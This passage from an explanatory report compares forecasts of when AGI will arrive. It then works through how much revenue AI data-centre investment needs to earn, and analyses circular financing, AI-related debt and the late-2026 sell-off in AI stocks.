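Counted from December 2026, five to twenty years means 2031 to 2046. Erdil's date and most of Hassabis's range fall within that period. The company leaders, Benaich, the AI Futures Project and the AI Digest respondents expect their milestones sooner, and the Metaculus median is about 20 months before the period starts. The dates from AI researchers and LEAP's superforecasters fall just after it ends, and the date from LEAP's experts falls four years after. Both LEAP dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100 and would be later without that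 condition.

Hinton's range therefore covers a gap between two groups of forecasters. Few of them would give a date in the middle of his range as their best guess, but they may still consider such a date plausible. Nearly half of the probability in the Metaculus forecast was after 2030, and LEAP's figures imply about a one-in-three chance of AGI by 2046.

### Why the dates differ

Some of these forecasts are compatible because they are about different machines. Kokotajlo's date of November 2027 is for a machine that replaces programmers at an AI company, and LEAP's date of 2050 is for one that outperforms leading professionals in every desk occupation. Part of the gap between the dates is the time it would take to get from the first machine to the second.

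Definitions don't explain all the differences between forecasts. The AI Digest respondents and the researchers in the AI Impacts survey both forecast HLMI, but their dates are 17 years apart. The AI Digest group answered over a year later, after AI had progressed further. Most of them had also found the survey through a newsletter or social media posts about AI, so they were probably more excited or worried about AI than the average researcher.

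Requiring physical work should delay a milestone if robots improve more slowly than software. HLMI requires it and LEAP's AGI does not, yet LEAP's experts give the later date, so other differences between the two groups must outweigh this one. The requirement can still make a large difference to one forecaster's dates. Someone who expects software to do all desk work by 2032 might expect to wait another fifteen years for a robot that can rewire an old house.

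Cost probably matters less. LEAP allows a system to cost five times as much as a human worker, while HLMI has to be cheaper than one. If the cost of running a given system halved every year, it would fall from five times a worker's cost to equal it in 2.3 years. If it halved every three years, that would take seven years.

Deployment can add much more time, because companies have to reorganise work, satisfy regulators and persuade customers. Erdil expects rapid economic growth 10 to 15 years after AI can do all remote work. LEAP's experts expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, while Wladawsky-Berger notes that some industry leaders predict overall unemployment of at least 10–20% by then. Those leaders must expect AI to improve and employers to adopt it very quickly.

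Forecasters also have different incentives. Company leaders need investors and recruits, and both are easier to attract if AGI seems close. Benaich profits if AI companies do well. The AI Futures Project wants governments and companies to slow AI development, and a forecast for 2027 makes that seem more urgent. Academics may have the opposite incentive, since colleagues will remember a failed prediction of AGI for longer than an overcautious one. These incentives don't make a forecast wrong. Company leaders also see models before the public does, which may be one reason they did well in Todd's comparison.

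Forecasters disagree most deeply about feedback, meaning how much AI will speed up its own development. Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 even if AI's contribution to the pace of research grows no further, because the pace is already so high. In their forecasts, further feedback brings that date forward by months. Feedback matters more afterwards, when automated researchers would have to master everything else. Depending on how strong they expect feedback to be at that stage, forecasters could put AGI anywhere from soon after the automated researcher to decades later.

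Forecasters can also agree about test scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives Lifland and Erdil as an example.

### Can accuracy over months predict accuracy over decades?

Accuracy on short-term questions probably doesn't make a forecaster's AGI date much more credible. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later scored about equally well on their 2025 forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their views on humanity's long-term risks. This finding also compares short-term accuracy with long-term views, though it doesn't test AGI dates.

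Short-term forecasts mainly test how well forecasters predict the speed of a trend. Over two years, a time horizon that doubles every four months grows 64-fold, and one that doubles every seven months grows about 11-fold. By 2028 it should be obvious which rate was closer. But forecasters could all predict the rate correctly and still disagree about how long a horizon AGI needs, or whether the trend will last.

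Todd found that company leaders' six-month predictions take up to 18 months to come true. This could mean that predictions run up to 12 months late, or that they take up to three times as long as predicted. The difference matters more for longer forecasts. If a leader said in 2025 that AGI would arrive in four years, the first rule would mean 2030 at the latest, while the second could mean 2037.

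Armstrong and Sotala add that experts judge best when they repeat a task often and quickly learn whether they were right. Someone who forecasts test scores gets that practice every few months, but nobody has had it with AGI. The 2022 tournament's next group of questions resolves in 2030 and will test forecasts over a longer period. Subject experts gave a 9% chance that Nick Bostrom would say by then that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave 1%.

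## How much AI must earn to repay the investment

Investors in AI can lose money even if it improves as fast as the most optimistic forecasters expect. Whether they do depends on how much revenue the new data centres bring in before their chips become obsolete. A short calculation gives the revenue needed, which can be compared with what AI companies earn.

### The calculation

A data centre's owner first pays running costs such as electricity, staff and repairs. The share of revenue left over is the margin. It has to cover depreciation, which is the value the chips and buildings lose each year, and the return that investors demand for tying up their money. So:

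required yearly revenue = (depreciation + return) ÷ margin

Suppose a company spends $500 billion, with 60% ($300 billion) going to chips that last five years and 40% ($200 billion) to buildings that last twenty. Depreciation is then $60 billion plus $10 billion a year. A 10% return adds $50 billion, for a total of $120 billion. With a 60% margin, the company needs annual revenue of $120 billion ÷ 0.6, or $200 billion. The table changes one assumption at a time.

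| Assumption | Required yearly revenue |
|---|---|
| As above | $200 billion |
| Chips last six years | $183 billion |
| Chips last three years | $267 billion |
| Investors demand 15% | $242 billion |
| The margin is 40% | $300 billion |

The split between chips and buildings is realistic. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a mid-sized AI campus costs $8.2 billion, about two-thirds of it for computing equipment. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports a similar split at Google, where about 65% of technical investment in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment and the rest on data centres. Google generally expects to use the equipment for six years, while the data centres have lives of seven to 40 years.

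The formula applies a 10% return to the full $500 billion every year. That is correct if the owner keeps replacing worn-out equipment, so that investors always have $500 billion invested. If investors instead take their money back as the equipment ages, equal payments like those on a mortgage would be enough. The required revenue would then be about $171 billion with five-year chips and $240 billion with three-year chips.

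The margin is the most fragile assumption. In the first example, running costs are $80 billion. If competition cut prices by 25% and the company sold the same amount of computing, its revenue would fall to $150 billion, leaving $70 billion after running costs. That would exactly cover depreciation, so investors would earn nothing.

### Sequoia's $600 billion question

The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital made this kind of calculation famous in June 2024 with *AI's $600B Question*. It starts from the yearly revenue of Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips. It doubles this figure because chips were about half the cost of an AI data centre, then doubles it again so that the businesses buying the computing could keep a 50% gross margin. The result, $600 billion, implies that Nvidia was selling chips at a rate of about $150 billion a year.

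Sequoia then subtracted a generous guess at AI revenue, including $10 billion a year each for Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta. That left a "hole" of $500 billion. Nine months earlier, the same calculation had given required revenue of $200 billion and a hole of $125 billion.

The $600 billion is the total that one year's investment must earn over its life, not the amount it must earn every year. By Sequoia's method, $500 billion of data-centre costs must earn $1 trillion in all. The formula above gives $200 billion a year, which also comes to $1 trillion over the five years the chips last. If companies invested $500 billion every year, five years' worth of chips would eventually be running at once, and the industry would need to earn roughly $1 trillion each year.

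Nvidia's latest quarter makes the question almost three times as large. Its data-centre sales of $107.6 billion, annualised and doubled twice, give $1.7 trillion.

AI revenue has grown faster than spending since 2024, but from a much lower base. OpenAI's annual revenue has grown roughly 15-fold since Sequoia wrote, from $3.4 billion to about $50 billion, while Nvidia's has tripled. In dollars, though, Nvidia's annual revenue rose by more than $300 billion and OpenAI's by less than $50 billion.

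Sequoia's timing was also wrong. It thought the chip shortage had ended and that Nvidia's next chip would bring "a final surge in demand". More than two years later, Nvidia's sales are still doubling every year.

### Spending and revenue in 2026

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend $720–740 billion this year, including a record $210 billion in the third quarter, according to Fitzgerald. Chang (2026) notes in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* that this year's total is nearly three times what they spent two years ago. Van Nieuwerburgh includes Oracle and projects that the five companies will spend more than $800 billion, up from more than $400 billion in 2025.

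Applying the assumptions of the first example to these totals gives the revenue they require.

| | Chips last five years | Chips last three years |
|---|---|---|
| Four companies' 2026 spending ($730 billion) | $292 billion a year | $389 billion a year |
| Five companies' 2025 and 2026 spending ($1.2 trillion) | $480 billion a year | $640 billion a year |

These figures are somewhat too high for AI alone, because the companies also buy other things. Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51 billion of the $79 billion Amazon spent in the third quarter, and much of the rest presumably went on warehouses and deliveries. If the non-cloud share was the same all year, excluding it would lower the $292 billion by about $30 billion.

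OpenAI and Anthropic passed a combined annualised revenue of $100 billion in July. OpenAI's share was about $50 billion at the end of November. Anthropic earns more than OpenAI and loses much less, according to 박's (2026) Korean account of *Wall Street Journal* reporting, *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*.

The big cloud businesses also sell AI. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in the third quarter and Microsoft Azure's rose by 48%. But cloud revenue includes ordinary storage and computing, and adding it to the AI companies' revenue would count some money twice. When a law firm pays Anthropic and Anthropic pays Amazon for computing, Anthropic and Amazon both record revenue, but only the law firm's payment is new money.

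This chain of payments also raises the amount that final customers have to spend. The $480 billion is what data-centre owners need to receive. If AI companies spent 70% of their revenue on computing and kept the rest for staff, marketing and profit, their customers would have to pay $686 billion for the owners to receive that amount.

However, companies can earn a return on some of the computing without selling AI to outside customers. Google and Meta use AI to choose advertisements and rank posts, so part of their return appears as advertising revenue. Better advertisements could pay for a lot of chips, but outsiders cannot easily tell how much of that revenue the companies would have earned anyway.

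If AI revenue started from $100 billion in July 2026 and doubled every year, it would reach $480 billion in autumn 2028, when the chips from 2025 would be about three years old. Fitzgerald also thinks the four largest spenders will probably invest $1 trillion in 2027, which would raise the required revenue by another $400 billion a year.

### How long a chip keeps earning

Google's six years is an accounting estimate of how long it will use a server, which may earn less in its sixth year than in its first. Sequoia argued that chips lose value faster than investors expect because Nvidia keeps releasing better ones. Sequoia expected the B100, which Nvidia had just announced, to perform 2.5 times as well as its predecessor and cost 25% more, doubling performance per dollar.

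A chip can run for five years and still be a disappointing investment if improvements like this halve its yearly earnings every two years. The first three years would then bring in 79% of its five-year earnings, and the fifth year only 9%. A company that spreads the cost evenly over five years would still value the chip at 40% of its purchase price after three years, with only 21% of the earnings still to come.

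Older chips can earn money for longer when computing is scarce, because customers who cannot get enough new chips will pay for old ones. Once a company has bought a chip, it makes sense to keep it running as long as customers pay more than the electricity and upkeep cost. In October Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said "we still have demand that exceeds supply." Microsoft had spent less than analysts predicted, which it blamed on delays in getting capacity from other companies.

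Better software also lets old chips do more work. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve economists, cites an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year, so an old chip can do much more than it could when it was new. But its owner benefits only if prices fall more slowly than efficiency rises, and everyone else's chips can run the better software too. The five-year assumption is reasonable while the shortage lasts, but a glut would make three years more realistic.

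### OpenAI's missed target

In December 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was behind its revenue targets for the fourth quarter. According to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026), its annualised revenue at the end of November was roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's internal expectations. The company must have expected about $62 billion. The *Journal*'s sources partly blamed the poor reception of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2.

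Annualised revenue is an informal measure that scales a company's revenue for a quarter, a month or even a day up to a full year. The choice of period matters when revenue is growing quickly, and OpenAI would not tell Forlini which one it uses. 杨 (2026) reports in *曝 OpenAI 今年 Q4 营收未能跟上内部目标* that OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter, which comes to $40 billion a year. But OpenAI gave its annualised revenue at the end of September as about $50 billion, presumably because it used a shorter and more recent period.

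The same report gives OpenAI's adjusted operating margin for the third quarter as −109%, meaning it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. The margin had improved from −150% in the second quarter, but revenue had grown by nearly 50%, so the loss rose from about $10 billion to about $11 billion. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year and has $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for almost three years at that rate.

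Two flat months at one company are weak evidence about the whole industry. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was nearly three times that of a year earlier, and some of its potential customers may have chosen Anthropic or Google. OpenAI replied that its advertising business was growing rapidly and that its annualised revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter. But the miss shows how little room for error a company has when it bases its spending plans on continued revenue growth. According to 박, OpenAI has committed to buying about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade.

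### Do customers get their money's worth?

AI companies can keep raising their revenue only if customers gain more from AI than they pay for it. If customers do, the gains should eventually appear in productivity, which is how much workers produce per hour.

In programming, where businesses have adopted AI fastest, it has increased coding more than it has increased finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. At the top of that range, programmers did about 2.2 times as much coding for each release (2.8 times the coding for 1.3 times the releases).

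This matters for the revenue calculation because many business customers pay based on how much they use a model but benefit from the software they release. An AI company's sales can therefore rise much faster than its customers' output. Some of the extra coding may still be worthwhile, for example if it makes existing software more reliable or leads to releases later. But customers who find that it does neither will probably cut back.

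Evidence for the whole economy is similar. Carollo and colleagues find that AI use is growing rapidly but that most American firms use it lightly or not at all. They also find that its effect on productivity has been small so far, and that the recent rise in productivity growth mostly began before generative AI could have caused it. They still expect large and lasting gains eventually. Low use leaves room for revenue to grow, so poor returns now do not necessarily mean poor returns later.

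In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the Harvard economist Furman (2026) calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate how much the data-centre boom had raised GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. About one percentage point of that went on imports, which do not add to American output. In the model, the boom therefore raised GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the extra spending by people whose shares have risen.

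Furman's best-known earlier figure is that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US GDP growth in the first half of 2025 (Fortune, 2025). He calculated it by adding up the parts of GDP, without estimating how much the economy would have grown without the boom. He said at the time that if there had been no boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would probably have produced some growth elsewhere.

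Neither number measures whether the investment will pay off, because building a data centre raises GDP by the value of the American work that goes into it, even if nobody uses the building. It is more useful to compare the required revenue of $480 billion with GDP. Furman puts total spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, so $480 billion is about 1.4%. If American customers alone paid all of it, AI would need to be worth at least that much to them each year. Foreign customers will pay part of it, but a benefit of that size should be visible in the productivity statistics, and so far it is not.

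### The case that there is no bubble

People who reject the bubble argument can accept the whole calculation and still expect the investment to pay off. Railways and power stations also cost a great deal before they earned anything. Revenue at the leading AI companies has been growing several times faster than at ordinary businesses, and the required $480 billion is less than five times what OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning in July.

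The shortage of computing is better evidence against a bubble than the growth rates are, because companies in a bubble usually build more than customers want. Cloud companies instead report more demand than they can meet. Amazon expects its cloud revenue to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. It has an interest in sounding confident, but it is also spending about $220 billion this year to back that forecast.

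The cloud companies' shrinking free cash flow is less alarming than it looks. Free cash flow is the money left after a company has paid for its operations and investments. By Fitzgerald's count, the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft fell by 70% in a year to $62 billion, and in the latest quarter it was negative at each company except Microsoft. This measure subtracts the whole cost of a data centre as the company pays for it, before the centre has earned much, so even a very profitable data centre would reduce free cash flow at first. But the fall does mean that the companies increasingly need outside finance, including debt, which makes them more vulnerable if revenue comes late.

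Investors have also become more selective. *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?* (Mathis, 2026) describes a possible soft landing in which investors withdraw money from weaker AI businesses and keep funding stronger ones. JPMorgan's David Lebovitz said that markets were starting to "differentiate between players, business models and financing approaches". This would be a healthy sign, because investors in a bubble tend to buy anything connected with the fashionable technology, but it could also be an early stage of a wider retreat.

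Even if the optimists are right about demand, competition could pass most of the gains to customers. Sequoia expected cheap computing to help start-ups and hurt the investors who had paid for the chips.

### What Nvidia's profits can prove

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October, 103% more than a year earlier. Its net income was $65.3 billion and its gross margin 74.8%, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). People often cite Nvidia as proof that the AI boom is different from the dotcom boom, because most of the dotcom companies that collapsed in 2000 had never made a profit.

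Nvidia forecasts revenue of about $130 billion for the next quarter. *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing, notes that that quarter has an extra week. Per week, the forecast is only about 4% above the quarter just finished, whereas revenue grew by 20% in the quarter before. Companies often forecast cautiously, so this is at most a hint that growth is slowing.

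The largest cloud companies paid $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue, and smaller AI clouds and other businesses paid the remaining $47.5 billion. These sales show that the buyers expect to make money from the chips, but not whether they will. Nvidia can make a fortune even if its customers don't profit from AI, although its sales will eventually fall if they don't.

Accounting rules make the boom look more profitable while it lasts. When Nvidia sells $60.1 billion of equipment at its usual margin, it immediately records a gross profit of about $45 billion. If the buyers expect to use the equipment for six years, they record a cost of only $2.5 billion in the first quarter and the rest later. If they then stopped buying, Nvidia's profit on new sales would disappear, while the buyers would still have years of depreciation to record.

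### A bubble in prices or in earnings

John Higgins, chief markets economist at the research firm Capital Economics, distinguishes the usual bubble in share prices from a rarer kind, in which prices look reasonable compared with earnings but the earnings are too high to last.

Rogelberg (2026) reports in *One AI bubble has already burst* that Higgins, judging by share prices, thought in March 2026 that the AI bubble had already burst. The ratio of technology companies' share prices to their earnings per share had been falling since about October 2025 and was at its lowest since the pandemic. By his measure, even its 2024 peak was less than half its dotcom-era peak. He was more worried about earnings, which could drop if demand for AI disappointed or the whole economy weakened.

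The usual test for an overpriced share, the ratio of its price to its earnings, can miss this second kind of bubble. Suppose a chip company earns $10 a share and its shares cost $300, or 30 times earnings. A boom doubles its earnings to $20 and the price rises to $400. The shares now cost only 20 times earnings, so they seem cheaper. If customers then cut their orders and earnings return to $10, the price will fall to $200 even if investors still pay 20 times earnings, and anyone who bought at $400 will have lost half their money.

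## Debt, circular deals and the fall in AI stocks in autumn 2026

If a large AI company could not pay its bills, its suppliers and the suppliers' lenders would lose money. Such losses spread further because companies are paying for more of the AI build-out with debt, and because some suppliers use circular financing, in which they fund their own customers.

### A dollar's route round the circle

Suppose a chipmaker pays $10 billion for shares in an AI company. The AI company agrees to rent computing from a data-centre firm for $8 billion a year over five years. The data-centre firm shows this contract to lenders, borrows $20 billion at 10% interest and spends all of it on the chipmaker's chips. (A real firm would also need a building.)

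The chipmaker's investment goes to the AI company, which pays it to the data-centre firm as rent. The data-centre firm passes most of it to the lenders, whose money has already gone to the chipmaker. The chipmaker has invested $10 billion and recorded $20 billion of sales, although nobody outside the circle has yet bought any AI. Its investment covers only the first 15 months of rent, after which the AI company has to earn the money from customers or raise more.

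Suppose it can do neither and stops paying after two years. The data-centre firm has been spending $2 billion a year on electricity and upkeep and $5.3 billion on loan payments, and it still owes about $13 billion. It finds new tenants at half the old rent. That leaves $2 billion a year after running costs, or $6 billion over the three years before the chips wear out, so the lenders lose more than half of what they are owed. Halving the rent cuts the cash available for repayment by two-thirds, because electricity costs as much as before.

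The chipmaker loses most of its investment and at least one customer, and its used chips now compete with its new ones. Lenders also become more cautious. If they charged the next data-centre firm 16% instead of 10%, payments on the same $20 billion loan would rise to $6.1 billion a year, more than the $6 billion the firm would have left after running costs. That data centre would lose money even if its tenant always paid, so nobody would build it.

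The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has measured 14 real deals of this kind since 2023, described by Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*. The companies received about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in loans, and in return they promised their backers $1.4 trillion of future revenue. Even if they could spend all the money they received on those commitments, they would need another $450 billion from elsewhere. Vamvakidis and Wu warn that trouble at a company receiving the money would lower revenue forecasts and the value of both the investments in it and its debt. Wu has called this danger a "triple whammy", as Stan reports in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (2026).

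Suppliers in many industries help customers buy, as carmakers do when they offer loans. The circular deal in the example does no harm if the AI company's customers pay it enough to cover the rent. Until they do, the chipmaker's sales are poor evidence of demand, because its own investment helped pay for them.

### Nvidia's guarantee and CoreWeave's bonds

CNBC reported in August that Nvidia had guaranteed up to $105 billion in lease payments for OpenAI, one of its customers, on a data-centre campus in Ohio. Minevich (2026) uses the deal as an example of circular financing in *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous*, an opinion article for Fortune.

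Under the guarantee, Nvidia pays the rent only if OpenAI stops paying. This makes the rent more certain, which should let the campus's developers borrow more cheaply. Nvidia could afford the rent at present, because $105 billion is about five months of its latest profits and rent normally falls due over many years. But if OpenAI failed, other AI companies would probably be buying fewer chips too, and Nvidia's profits would already be falling.

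CoreWeave, which buys AI chips and rents them out, is a real company similar to the data-centre firm in the example. In October the yield on its bonds due in 2031 passed 16%, even though Nvidia had promised to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity through 2032. Minevich, citing Reuters, puts the chance that CoreWeave will default within five years at nearly 63%.

A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer at today's price would earn if the borrower paid in full, so the yield rises when the price falls. A five-year bond that pays $9 a year and repays $100 at the end yields 16% if its price falls to $77.

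The estimated chance of default is close to what a standard formula gives. Let s be the extra yield over US government bonds and R the share of their money that lenders expect to recover after a default. The yearly default rate that would justify the extra yield is roughly λ = s/(1 − R), and the chance of default within n years is 1 − e^(−λn). With government bonds yielding about 5%, s is 11 percentage points. If R is 40%, a common assumption, λ is about 18% a year and the five-year chance of default is 60%. If R is 20%, the five-year chance is 50%. The true chance is probably lower than these figures, because investors also want extra yield for taking the risk.

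### How much AI debt there is

Estimates of AI debt differ widely because they count different things. Morgan Stanley projects nearly $570 billion of new AI-related debt worldwide in 2026, more than double last year's total, according to a Bloomberg report that Minevich cites. The Bank of England had counted about $450 billion by the start of October, as Dina reports in *‘Not everybody always wins’* (2026).

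In November the Bank estimated that bonds from hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, would exceed $305 billion this year, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is a little over half of Morgan Stanley's total, if the two counts are comparable. Chipmakers, data-centre operators and other borrowers account for the rest.

The Bank's largest figure, more than $4 trillion, covers all the hyperscalers' debts and commitments, however old they are. Some of these do not appear as debt in the companies' accounts. A hyperscaler can have a separate company borrow money to build a data centre, then lease it from that company and guarantee some of the payments. Lenders to the hyperscaler may find it hard to tell how much it would owe if AI revenue fell short.

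### From the October record to December

Nvidia's shares reached a record on 6 October. By 20 November they had fallen 47.5%, while the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite had fallen 17.9% and the broader S&P 500 11.6% (Bomey, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*, 2026). Anthropic's flotation on 19 November, the largest ever, did not stop the fall.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Prices |
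|---|---|---|
| 12–16 October | Investors worry about borrowing costs and AI companies' profits | Chip shares and CoreWeave bonds fall |
| 5 November | Sell-off after votes for limits on data centres | Nvidia −9.3%, Nasdaq −5.5%, S&P 500 −4.4% |
| 12 November | Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's chief executive | |
| 19 November | Anthropic sells shares at $83 | Shares reach $115.10, close at about $97 |
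| 20 November | Reuters reports an inquiry into Nvidia's accounting | Nvidia −14%, Anthropic −8.5%, Nasdaq −5.3%, S&P 500 −3.7% |
| 23 November | Nvidia reinstates Huang | Nvidia rises more than 30% at first |
| 24 November | Sell-off resumes | Nvidia and Anthropic fall sharply |
| 4 December | OpenAI's revenue shortfall; Nvidia's quarterly filing is late | Nvidia −7.8%, Nasdaq −2.4%, S&P 500 −1.5%, Anthropic up more than 4% |

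Reports of the sell-off give different totals partly because they cover different periods. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Nasdaq closed at 24,315 on 5 November, 11.9% below its October record, which was therefore about 27,600. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) gives a close of 24,187 on 4 December, which is 12.4% below that record. If the index peaked at about the same time as Nvidia, it was near 22,660 on 20 November and had regained almost 7% by 4 December. Despite large swings during the month, the Nasdaq and the S&P 500 were both within 1% of their 5 November closes on 4 December.

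Minevich's figure for Nvidia's loss, "over 30%", is lower than Bomey's 47.5%, but it came a few days earlier. On 5 November the shares were only 2.6% below their price at the start of the year, because they had risen so much before October. Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) also gives Nvidia's drop on 4 December as 8.1%, but it was published before trading ended.

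### Weighing the causes

Doubts about whether AI investment will pay off were among the first causes of the sell-off, and they explain why it affected so many companies. 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that these doubts were already pulling down chip shares and CoreWeave's bonds in mid-October. The doubts returned in December with the report of OpenAI's revenue shortfall. Shares in SoftBank, a Japanese group that invested early in OpenAI, had been up 15% in Tokyo that day, but Associated Press says the report helped turn the gain into a 7% loss.

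Higher interest rates probably played a smaller part. The yield on ten-year US government bonds rose from 4.84% on 5 November to 5.02% on 4 December, which reduces the present value of a profit due in ten years by less than 2%. The yield also fell on both of those days, so rising general interest rates cannot explain why AI shares fell then. The much larger rise in CoreWeave's borrowing costs matters more, but it partly reflects the same doubts about returns.

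The votes on data centres are a plausible cause of the fall on 5 November. In the midterm elections two days earlier, voters had overwhelmingly backed moratoriums on building them. Chipmakers, cloud companies and makers of power equipment led the fall, which would make sense if investors expected fewer new data centres. Taiwan's share index also had its largest ever fall in points, according to The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026). But shares rose strongly on the day after the elections, so investors either reacted late or had other worries too. Limits on construction could even help owners of existing data centres by letting them charge higher rents.

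Nvidia fell much further than the market, so some of its losses must have had causes specific to the company. Its CEO, Jensen Huang, resigned after 33 years there, amid a scandal over an affair with a woman whom US officials accuse of having ties to Chinese intelligence. *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Peck, 2026) reports that President Trump urged the board to bring him back. Trump later said the government had no evidence that Huang had broken the law.

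Huang's return is useful evidence because it was a surprise. *Nvidia’s Board Reinstates Jensen Huang As CEO In Surprise Move* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia's new chair had ruled it out only five days earlier. Global Times' *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO with immediate effect* (2026) reported that day that the shares had risen by more than 30% after the announcement. That rise would have recovered about a third of what the shares had lost since October if it had lasted, but they fell again the next day, according to CNA's *Nvidia, Anthropic end sharply lower as AI selloff resumes* (2026). Trump's support may also have eased fears of tougher export controls, so Huang's absence probably accounted for less than a third of the loss.

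The accounting inquiry could matter more in the long run. On 20 November Reuters reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock-market regulator, was investigating Nvidia's accounting. On 4 December Nvidia confirmed that its quarterly filing would be late and that it had found a "material weakness" in its financial controls, according to 每日经济新闻's *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售* (2026). Such a weakness means that the controls might miss a serious error, though Nvidia's published revenue may still be correct. Investors rely on that revenue as evidence of demand for AI, so a large correction would hurt many other companies' shares.

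Export controls mainly threaten companies that sell chips. Senators questioned Huang on 3 December about Nvidia chips that had reached China, and both parties want closer scrutiny of such sales. Tighter rules could reduce revenue at Nvidia and its competitor AMD, but that risk does little to explain why shares in Oracle, which rents out computing power, were at their lowest price in more than three years.

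### A correction or a burst bubble?

By 20 November, both the Nasdaq and the S&P 500 were in a correction, having fallen more than 10% from a recent high. When a bubble bursts, investors also stop believing in the future profits they paid for. Prices then stay low for years, and companies that depend on new investment run out of money.

| Sign of a burst bubble | Evidence by early December 2026 |
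|---|---|
| Cloud companies cut chip orders | Nvidia raised its revenue outlook in November |
| Rents for computing collapse | In October cloud companies still reported more demand than they could meet |
| Even strong AI companies cannot raise money | Anthropic completed a record flotation |
| Weak companies lose access to credit | CoreWeave's bond yield passed 16% in October |
| Falls spread well beyond AI | On 4 December more S&P 500 shares rose than fell |

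Most of this evidence points to a correction, though CoreWeave's bonds are a warning. Investors still distinguished between AI companies. On 4 December, Anthropic's shares reached a record after seven daily rises in a row, while most AI shares fell.

Minevich reports that investment in AI companies worldwide fell from $239.1 billion in the first quarter to $153.1 billion in the second and $103.3 billion in the third. A few very large deals can distort a quarter's total, but another steep fall would suggest that private companies were running short of money.

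Orders and rents are better guides than a few weeks of share prices. After the dotcom peak in March 2000, the Nasdaq fell 34% in five weeks and 78% by October 2002. It rallied by more than 30% at least three times on the way down, so a large rebound like Nvidia's on 23 November does not rule out further falls.

### How much wider damage?

The IMF estimates that a collapse of the AI boom could lower world economic growth in 2028 by up to 1.3 percentage points. In this scenario, AI disappoints or AI companies earn far less than investors expected. American investment falls, Asian countries export less, share prices plunge and the dollar weakens. According to 凤凰网, the IMF stressed that this was not a forecast and did not say how likely it was. In the IMF's two other scenarios, AI raises productivity, either quickly or after shortages of chips and other equipment have pushed up inflation.

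The IMF expects global growth of 3.1% this year (Lawder, *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*, 2026). If growth in 2028 would otherwise be about the same, the worst case would reduce it to 1.8%. World output is roughly $120 trillion, so losing 1.3% of it would mean about $1.6 trillion less in goods and services in one year.

In January the IMF had estimated that an AI correction would lower growth by only about 0.4 points, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IMF Sees AI Lifting Growth but Warns of Correction Risk*. A correction is milder than a collapse, so the difference between the estimates does not mean the danger has tripled. But the world economy depends more on AI investment than it did in January.

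Falling share prices could also hurt the economy by making households spend less. Nasdaq companies lost more than $4 trillion in market value in the week to 20 November. If shareholders cut spending by 3 cents for each dollar lost, spending would fall by $120 billion, or about 0.4% of US GDP. That is an upper estimate for this episode, because foreigners own some of the shares and prices have since partly recovered. A deeper fall would have a larger effect, including outside America, because US consumer spending makes up almost a fifth of world GDP (S&P Global, 2025).

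The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, focuses more on how losses would spread. It describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". According to the report, the links this financing creates make trouble in one market more likely to spread to others. Such effects have been limited so far, although some hedge funds made the recent price swings larger by reducing their borrowing.

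Hedge funds can make a fall worse because they often buy shares with borrowed money. Suppose a fund has $100 of its own, borrows $200 and buys $300 of shares. If prices fall 10%, the shares are worth $270 and the fund has only $70 of its own money left. To keep its holdings at three times its own money, it has to sell $60 of shares, leaving $210. Those sales push prices down further and may force other funds to sell. The Bank warns that in a more severe fall, investors might also have to sell government bonds, which would raise borrowing costs for everyone.

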